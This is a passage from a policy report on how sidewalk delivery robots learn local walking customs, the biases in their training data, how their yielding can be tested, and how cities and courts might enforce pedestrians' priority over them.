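Another dataset, *Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), has a similar limitation. It records 74 people in Michigan and Toulouse working around a robot in a small room. The robot in Michigan weighed 24.5 kg and the one in Toulouse weighed 227 kg. If the Toulouse participants kept further away, nobody could tell whether the reason was their culture or the size of the robot. Using both robots at both sites would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

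### Prompting a general model with local rules

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input. An operator could give it a camera picture and a page of local customs and ask what the robot should do. In the best case, it could handle a scene that nobody had programmed or recorded, such as mourners leaving a church or a bakery queue that bends around a lamp post. Moving the robot to another city would only require a new page of customs.

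Such a model's behavior is hard to check in advance. A city official can read the instructions but can't predict from them how the model will respond to every scene, and a new version may respond differently to the same instructions.

*PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild form of this problem. The study used a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to play 600 synthetic pedestrians answering questions about meeting a robot. Switching to a smaller Gemini model could move some pedestrians into or out of groups such as "high caution" and "low robot trust". This is only a nuisance in a simulation, but if a similar model steered a delivery robot, an upgrade could change whom the robot waits for even if the written rules stayed the same.

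A large vision-language model running on a small robot would probably also be too slow to choose a new movement ten times a second, as Chen and colleagues' vehicle did. It would be more practical for the model to choose from a short list of tested settings, such as "keep left" or "wait behind the queue", and leave the driving to an ordinary planner. Testers could then check each setting thoroughly, though they would still have to check how well the model chooses.

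### Moving a robot from Michigan to Singapore

Suppose an operator trains a robot in Michigan, where people pass on the right, and ships it to Singapore, where they tend to pass on the left. A woman walks towards it from 8 meters away. Each is moving at 1.3 meters per second, so they will meet in about three seconds.

The robot moves to its right and she moves to her left, which puts them on the same side of the path because they are facing each other. The robot learned to predict people's movements in Michigan, so it still expects her to move to her right and waits for her to do so. She may wait too, or cross over just as the robot does. If each correction takes a second, they have time for about two before they are face to face.

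If 80 percent of people in a place keep left, a robot that keeps right will move into the person's path in 80 percent of head-on encounters. Changing it to keep left would cut that to 20 percent. In a narrow corridor where only 60 percent keep left, the same change would help much less, cutting conflicts from 60 to 40 percent. There, the robot would do better to slow down early and take whichever side the person leaves free.

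With map-based rules, the operator can change which side the robot keeps to in minutes, but must also change the robot's forecast of how others will move. Otherwise the robot will keep left while expecting everyone else to keep right. With a prompted model, the operator edits a sentence and then has to repeat the tests.

A robot that learns from recordings needs new data from Singapore. *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (Tong, Simoni and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to collect it. The researchers steered a small robot through 101 trips on a Stockholm campus and logged sidewalk width, crowding and walking speed without storing images of people. An operator could log which side people pass on in the same way before its robots made any deliveries.

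Even a robot that must always yield needs to learn local customs, because it has to choose which edge of the sidewalk to wait at. If it chooses the wrong edge, it will be in the path of the person it is waiting for.

### When the recordings teach the wrong priority

Copying local behavior works well for choosing which side to pass on, because neither side is inherently better and people only need to agree on one. But it can mislead a robot about who should yield. Most laws require robots to yield, yet field studies have found that people often step aside for them, so a robot that learns from those encounters can learn that it has priority.

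The calculation is the same as for the man at the bus stop. Suppose an operator's logs contain many encounters in which a robot could either hold its course or stop, and it held its course nine times out of ten because people got out of the way. The method then assigns stopping a penalty that is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the penalty for holding course. A planner that minimizes the penalty will hold its course. The logs don't record that the law required the robot to stop, or that some of those people had no real choice about moving.

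Recordings of pedestrians with no robots present reduce this problem but don't solve it. A robot that imitates how pedestrians treat one another will plan to go first about half the time, which is still more often than Florida law allows.

The problem can also come from the forecast. An engineer may write a strict rule against hitting or crowding people, but if the forecasting model has learned that people step aside for robots, it will predict a clear path, and the robot will drive on. People do step aside, and those encounters go into the next round of training data, which makes the model more confident that people will yield.

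Even carefully collected data can contain such lessons. In the ACME recordings from Singapore and Spain, operators could make the robot say "Excuse Me", "Attention, Robot Here" or "Please Give Way". They used "Excuse Me" and "Please Give Way" mainly when pedestrians were in the robot's path or very close to it. A model trained to copy the operators would learn to ask people to move when its path is blocked.

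Recorded yielding can carry other biases. In a field experiment reported by NITC, a transportation research program at Portland State University, Black and white men in identical clothes repeatedly crossed the same intersection. Twice as many cars passed the Black men without stopping, and the Black men waited 32 percent longer than the white men. A vehicle that learned from those drivers could learn to discriminate. Custom can also break the law. *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, a comparison of France and Japan, recorded pedestrians crossing against red lights.

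A robot that learns it has priority can reasonably be defended where stepping aside is easy and voluntary. If people are happy to move, the robot has learned a real local custom, and following the law strictly would slow everyone down. But an average over thousands of people hides the few who couldn't easily move.

A better solution is for the robot to learn some customs and for its designer to set others by hand. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) describes a planner that scores paths by adding a learned term for social behavior to separate terms for avoiding obstacles and reaching the goal. A designer could add to this score a fixed penalty for making a pedestrian stop or swerve. The robot would learn from local people which side to pass on and how much distance to keep, while the duty to yield would come from the law.

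The fixed cost has to outweigh whatever the robot learns from the data. In the example above, any cost over 2.2 would make the robot stop. If the robot had held its course 99 times out of 100, the cost would have to exceed 4.6. A firm rule that excludes any path likely to make a pedestrian give way would be safer, but it would bring back the freezing problem in a crowd. The designer therefore has to decide how much delay to accept to uphold the duty to yield, since recordings can't provide the answer.

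### Canes, wheelchairs and other rare cases

A robot learns least about people who use wheelchairs or canes, for whom its mistakes matter most. ACME contains 3,013 robot trips, so if one in a thousand included a close encounter with a wheelchair user, it would have about three such encounters. Its situation labels include narrow corridors, queues and blind corners, but not wheelchairs or canes, so a researcher can't easily find any encounters with people who use them.

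Models also tend to handle rare cases badly because training rewards being right on average. A model that handles 999 encounters perfectly and blocks one wheelchair user still gets an excellent score. And if people yield more to taller people, as they did in the shopping street, the people recorded for training may give less room to someone who is sitting down.

Operators could collect these encounters by paying people who use wheelchairs, canes and guide dogs to meet the robots in many settings. Fifty people with 20 encounters each would supply a thousand examples, far more than months of ordinary driving would. Operators should also record what each participant wanted the robot to do. Otherwise, if a wheelchair user backed up only because she had to, the robot could learn to expect wheelchair users to yield.

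When the robot detects a mobility aid, or may have detected one, it could stop following learned customs and fall back on a simple written rule, such as leaving 4 feet of clear width or retreating to the last wide place. This doesn't help if the robot fails to recognize a cane, so even weak evidence of a mobility aid should trigger the switch. The robot would sometimes retreat unnecessarily for people carrying umbrellas, but that is a minor drawback.

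### Testing a custom before release

Chen and colleagues' mirrored tests are a good model for checking which side a robot passes on. They ran every random scenario twice, the second time with left and right reversed. A planner with no preference should then pass on each side about half the time, and the conventional planner they used for comparison split 45 to 55. A robot ready for Singapore should clearly favor the left in both versions, except where the path is too narrow for the custom to apply.

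Checking that a robot gives pedestrians priority requires a different test, in which the pedestrian refuses to make way. Testers should walk or roll straight ahead at a normal pace and record whether the robot stops in time and then clears the way. If it does both in 300 encounters out of 300, its true failure rate is probably below 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That bound applies only to the kinds of encounter tested, so encounters with wheelchairs on narrow sidewalks would need a separate 300 trials.

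The testers' choice of pedestrians also matters. Tan and colleagues compared three strategies in 7,488 simulated runs: dodging late, pulling aside early to wait, and sharing the avoidance with the pedestrian. They then put the same 202 synthetic pedestrians under time pressure and changed nothing else. In 22 percent of comparisons, this reversed which of two strategies delayed pedestrians less. Rankings by the robot's travel time reversed in only 9 percent. A company that tests only how quickly its robots arrive could therefore miss most of the reversals in pedestrian delay.

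Early yielding did worse than shared avoidance. It added an average of 1.06 seconds to each pedestrian's trip, compared with 0.65 seconds for shared avoidance, and the robot hit pedestrians in 5.4 percent of runs, compared with 2.1 percent. These results apply to one version of early yielding, tested in a simulation that used a language model to generate pedestrians' behavior and didn't include the shape of a wheelchair. Still, they suggest that a robot designed to yield can delay people more than one that isn't.

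Tan and colleagues' way of measuring delay would be useful in any release test. They ran each scene with and without the robot and compared how long the pedestrians took. They also reported the average delay for the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians, which was about four times the overall average. A city could set a limit on the average delay for that tenth to identify robots that seriously obstruct a few people but are harmless to most.

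### Who approves an update

In the United States, the operator generally decides, because robot laws mainly regulate weight, speed and location. South Korea's safety certificates protect pedestrians from a bad update only if the update triggers a new test.

A workable rule would let operators install urgent fixes without waiting for approval, provided that they notify the regulator and rerun the standard tests within a week or two. After a robot crashes through a bus shelter, for example, its operator should be able to slow the fleet near glass the same day. Changes to who goes first, which side the robot passes on, or how far it stays from people would need approval beforehand.

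A national laboratory could test how robots handle priority once, on behalf of all cities, and ISO 4448 could supply the tests if it eventually covers passing and priority. Each city is better placed to approve its own local settings, and it should consult disabled residents as well as record the majority's habits.

Either kind of approval requires a fixed version of the software. A robot that keeps learning from each day's encounters may behave differently a month after its test, with no single update to review. Operators can still collect data continuously, but they should train each new version separately and test it before robots use it in public.

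## Who enforces the rules, and against whom

A duty to yield protects pedestrians only if somebody can spot a breach, trace it to a company and make that company pay or change its practices. This is hard to do for small breaches. For example, a delivery robot might stop on a curb ramp for two minutes, forcing a woman in a wheelchair to wait at the edge of the road.

### Two minutes on a curb ramp in Los Angeles

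In Los Angeles, the robot has broken the rules, because LADOT doesn't let robots "dwell", or wait, on curb ramps.

The woman may be the only person who notices, since to a remote supervisor it would look like an ordinary stop at a crossing. Every robot must carry a unique identifier, a toll-free number and an email address, but she has to read or photograph them before the robot drives off. The identifier must be "readily visible" but has no minimum size.

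A person with a complaint about a robot can call the company that operates it or the city's 311 line. A 311 complaint opens a ticket, which the operator must close. An operator that ignores its tickets can lose its permit or part of its fleet, so the person will probably get a response. But the company handles complaints about its own robots, and the rules contain no provision for the city to check its work.

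The City of Los Angeles ordinance (2023) lets LADOT, the police and the Bureau of Street Services enforce city and state law against operators. It gives none of them the main responsibility, so each can assume that another will act.

The city can suspend or revoke the operator's permit or cut its fleet. LADOT's rules also let the city refuse to renew the permit and bill the operator for its costs, but neither document sets a fine for a single bad stop. An officer might be able to cite the company under an ordinary law against blocking sidewalks. The most relevant rule lets the city revoke a permit if the operator fails the parking and dwelling standards "on a monthly basis", but it doesn't define how many bad stops in a month count as a failure. Revocation is far too severe for a robot that stops on a ramp for two minutes, so the city would probably close the complaint ticket without a penalty.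 It could more realistically threaten to cut the fleet by a few robots, at least if the company has a pattern of bad stops.

The surviving evidence would be her photograph, the ticket, the location data the operator sends to LADOT, and the robot's own recordings. That data might show that the robot paused near the corner, but satellite positions can be off by several metres between tall buildings, which is more than the width of a ramp. Video would settle the question, but the rules don't require the operator to keep any.

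LADOT also withholds data on individual robots from law enforcement unless the law compels it to share, for example through a subpoena. This sensible privacy rule means that one of the three enforcing bodies can't routinely see the evidence, and officers are unlikely to seek a subpoena over a two-minute stop.

### The same ramp in Missouri

Missouri has no state permit scheme for delivery robots, so enforcement falls mainly to the police. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires that a robot "not block public rights-of-way". Florida's rule includes the word "unreasonably" and Missouri's doesn't, so a breach should be easier to prove in Missouri. The robot must also display an identifying number and a means of identifying its operator.

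The section names no penalty or enforcing agency. Police would presumably have to rely on the general fines for traffic offences. An officer would need to see the blockage or find a witness, and then decide whom to cite. The section places the duty not to block on the "personal delivery device", which can't pay a fine. The company is the obvious one to cite, but the section doesn't make it liable for the fine. The Oklahoma provision in PocketLaw's *Personal delivery device* (2021) also sets no penalty, though it forbids obstruction and requires the robot to carry the operator's name and contact details.

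A California law lets police issue traffic citations to the manufacturers of driverless cars, Asperin (2026) reported in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. A legislature could make the operators of sidewalk robots liable in the same way.

To deter operators, a fine also has to be likely. If it is $100 and police catch one blockage in 500, each blockage costs the operator 20 cents on average. Some cities catch more breaches by shared scooter companies because they don't need an officer to be there. The City of San José's *Micro Mobility Violations and Citations* explains that the city can cite a company based on audits, inspections or data reports, and that it delivers the citations monthly. Some fines apply per occurrence and others per day.

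San José issues no citation if the company fixes the problem within a grace period. That works for a badly parked scooter, which stays there until somebody moves it. A robot that blocks a ramp for two minutes and then leaves would nearly always escape the fine, so a city that applied the scheme to robots would need to drop the grace period for ramps.

### Insurance, reports and map limits

**Insurance.** Missouri requires $100,000 of liability coverage, a common minimum in state laws. The amount covers the "combined operations" of all the robots under an operator's control, so a single serious injury could exhaust it. Los Angeles requires at least $1 million of general liability coverage and another $1 million in an umbrella policy. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices Version 1.0 Permit Application* treats a lapse in coverage as a material breach that lets the city end the permit and claim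 damages. A company can owe more than the required minimum, but a failing startup may have little money beyond its policy. Insurance also doesn't help the woman at the ramp, because she wasn't injured.

The Los Angeles permit requires the operator to cover the city's costs from lawsuits over a robot, including claims that a misplaced robot violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. This protects taxpayers but also gives the city less financial reason to enforce its own rules.

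Complaint lines miss many problems. According to WEHOonline, West Hollywood's seven complaints stood "in stark contrast" to accounts from residents and drivers, many of them recorded on video.

Mandatory reports avoid that problem for collisions if the operator knows about them. Los Angeles requires operators to describe collisions with "any form of traffic or property". The rule sets no deadline and doesn't mention pedestrians, though traffic law usually counts them as traffic. An operator could argue that a person who trips over a stationary robot hasn't been in a collision with it.

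A city can use software boundaries to keep robots off a street or out of a park. Los Angeles can set up special zones with their own fleet caps and operating rules. In an emergency, the city's Department of Transportation can order operators to deactivate and remove every robot in an area.

These limits can stop a robot from breaking a rule, while fines and lawsuits come afterwards. But they depend on an accurate map, and Starship at first blamed a mapping error when its robot blocked the ramp Emily Ackerman needed in Pittsburgh. The limits also can't make a robot yield to people, because the map doesn't show where people are.

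### Has anyone penalized an operator?

There appears to be no public record of a US city or police force fining a delivery robot operator, or suspending its permit, for blocking a sidewalk or failing to yield. Cities don't always publish decisions about individual permits, so such penalties may exist, but unpublished ones do little to deter other companies.

The closest known case is from Moscow. Traffic police there brought a charge over a robot that had blocked a sidewalk and forced pedestrians to walk in the road, according to www1.ru's *Traffic police fined a delivery robot for creating obstacles on the road* (2026). They relied on a general rule that road users must not create obstacles. Despite the headline, the court dismissed the case because it found that the robot wasn't an obstacle under the traffic rules. The account rests on a blogger's courtroom video, so it needs some caution.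 If the account is right, the case shows the risk of relying on a general traffic rule that wasn't written for robots.

Cities have more often stopped robots altogether than punished a particular breach:

- Tel Aviv suspended a trial of Yandex's grocery robots after residents complained about blocked sidewalks, as Globes' *Tel Aviv halts Yandex delivery robot trial* reported.
- New York City's transportation department sent FedEx a cease-and-desist letter that threatened to seize its robots. FedEx told CNN that the robot was only visiting for an event, according to WRAL TechWire.
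- Long Beach, California, asked delivery robots to leave while it wrote regulations, according to the Long Beach Post.

The nearest American example of an operator losing access over a blocked ramp is the pause the University of Pittsburgh imposed in 2019, which lasted only days.

In Chicago, neither Coco nor Serve has so far faced a publicly known penalty. ABC7 San Francisco reported that Coco apologized for the cluster of robots that blocked a sidewalk in August 2026, but it reported no sanction. In early December, nine months after one of its robots smashed a bus shelter, Serve was expanding into three South Side neighborhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). Both companies had announced fixes after the shelter crashes. This may have been faster than waiting for an official order,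 but it left the companies to decide which fixes were sufficient.

### The Los Angeles review

In September 2025, a motion by Los Angeles council member Hernandez (2025) sought ways to "streamline enforcement" before large events came to the city. It asked LADOT to analyze who is responsible for enforcement and recommend how to manage it. Los Angeles City Council's *Transportation Committee Report* (2025) records that all three members present on October 22 backed the motion.

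The council then asked LADOT for the review. In spring 2026, Hernandez expected the report later that year, according to LAist's *Delivery bots*, which mentions a possible charge for each robot trip but no proposal on enforcement. No LADOT report appears to have come out by early December.

The council has meanwhile pursued another part of the motion, on using the robots' data to survey city infrastructure. In its *Adopted Budget Recommendation* (2026), from June, the Los Angeles City Council told the Bureau of Engineering to report on how that data could help the city manage its assets and save money. Robots that can record damage to curb ramps could also record how long they stand on them, but the council didn't ask the bureau to report on that use.

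### Suing after an injury

An injured pedestrian can sue whether or not the city acts, usually for negligence. The pedestrian has to show that the operator owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. The woman who waited two minutes at the ramp has almost nothing to claim, because negligence law doesn't normally compensate people for a short delay. If she had gone into the road to get around the robot and a car had hit her, she would have a serious claim, though the operator would probably argue that she or the driver was at fault.

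In a negligence claim, breach of duty is often the hardest part to prove. Without a specific rule, the injured person has to show that a reasonable operator would have made the robot stop sooner or wait somewhere else, which probably means paying an expert to examine its software. A law requiring the robot to yield can replace much of that argument. In many US states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Other states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence, or let the defendant excuse it.

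Because a duty to yield to pedestrians exists to protect them, a pedestrian hit by a robot on a Florida sidewalk can point to the statute and doesn't have to establish how careful a robot should be. She still has to prove causation and harm. "Yield" is also vague, so an operator whose robot stopped in her path will argue that it yielded.

Missouri's section has no separate duty to yield, so she would have to rely on the ban on blocking and on the robot's ordinary pedestrian responsibilities. In Los Angeles, she could cite the permit rules, but a court might give them less weight than a statute.

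An injured person can also bring a separate product liability claim, which focuses on whether the machine was defective, for example because it had no rear-facing sensor. In many states, they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. For a design defect, they usually have to show that a safer design was practical, which might be easy for a missing sensor but hard for a forecasting model that wrongly predicted a mobility scooter's movement once in a million encounters. The parking attendant injured in Tempe has brought both kinds of claim and also alleges a failure to yield.

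In either kind of case, the operator holds most of the evidence. Courts can order a company to hand over recordings and can penalize it if it destroys them after it expects a lawsuit. A pedestrian should therefore write to the operator quickly, give the robot's number and the time of the incident, and ask it to preserve the video.

### Is the remote supervisor responsible?

A remote supervisor who carelessly drives a robot into somebody can be personally liable for negligence. In practice, the injured person will nearly always seek compensation from the company, because employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work and have more money. The legal position is less clear if the supervisor works for a contractor or lives in another country.

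Under Missouri's statute, an officer could also argue that a robot's supervisor is an operator. The statute defines the operator as the entity "or its agent" that controls or monitors the robot, and an agent is a person the company has made responsible for navigating and operating it. The definition of operator excludes anyone who "merely arranges for and dispatches" a delivery, so it probably doesn't cover many delivery apps.

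Los Angeles requires applicants to list the names and locations of all remote operators and prove that they have training certificates. After a crash, investigators could at least find out who was on duty.

Criminal charges are possible in an extreme case. In 2023, the safety driver of an Uber test car that had killed a pedestrian in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had earlier found no basis for charging Uber. The driver was in the car and had only that vehicle to supervise. It would be harder to blame someone who was supervising several robots and looked at the screen only after one of them sent an alert.

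Blaming supervisors can also hide the company's own decisions. Coco gave its remote operators extra training after one drove a robot through a bus shelter, according to the GRASP Lab. That was reasonable for an error of judgment, but a supervisor doesn't choose how many robots to watch, how much the video lags or how long a robot may wait on a ramp. The company should pay the fines for those problems, and supervisors should be personally liable mainly for recklessness.

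### Auditing yielding from the robots' logs

A city could avoid relying on witnesses by checking the robots' own logs. It would first have to define an encounter, such as any moment when a person is within 2 meters of the robot's planned path for the next five seconds. For each encounter, the operator would report:

- who slowed or changed course first
- whether the robot had already planned to stop when the person moved
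- how much clear width the robot left beside it
- how long it stood on a curb ramp while somebody was nearby
- whether the person then had to go around it, back up or leave the sidewalk.

An auditor can use the robot's plan to help judge whether a pedestrian stepped aside out of courtesy or because he had to. If the robot wasn't already braking when he moved, the auditor could rerun the same software on the recording, altered so that he keeps walking straight ahead, and check whether the robot would have stopped in time.

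An auditor could watch 1,000 randomly chosen 20-second encounters in under six hours. If robots failed to yield in 30 of them, the true failure rate would probably be between 2 and 4 percent. A random sample would include very few wheelchair users, so the auditor should also review every case where a robot stopped for a long time on a ramp with somebody nearby.

Operators could still understate the problem, even by accident, because a robot doesn't log an encounter with a person it fails to detect. City staff could watch a few corners, note the time of each encounter, and check whether it appears in the log. If the log contained 92 of the 100 encounters they saw, the auditor would know that about 8 percent were missing. Los Angeles can already revoke the permit of an operator that falsifies data and bar it from reapplying for at least a year.

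The main objection to audits is privacy, because they give companies a reason to keep video of people who never agreed to appear in it, and police may want that video for other purposes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found no proof that the city's robots were working with local police, but reported that other companies had given footage from delivery robots to law enforcement. Missouri bars operators from selling identifiable images and requires police to get a subpoena for them, but lets companies use the images to improve their products.

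A city archive of raw video would attract police requests and might be open to public records requests, which is a good reason not to let the city hold the video. Most of the measurements need only the positions and speeds of the robot and the people around it, which the operator could send without pictures. The auditor could view the sampled clips on the operator's system with faces blurred, and the operator could delete them after a fixed period. The auditor could still see wheelchairs and white canes, as the audit requires, but someone who knows the user of a distinctive wheelchair might recognize her.

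The city could then publish each operator's failure rate without releasing any footage. Los Angeles would have to make publication an explicit permit condition, because it treats data on individual robots as confidential. Its permit also requires operators to pay the city's legal costs when someone challenges the city's refusal to release their trade secrets, so keeping those records secret costs the city very little.
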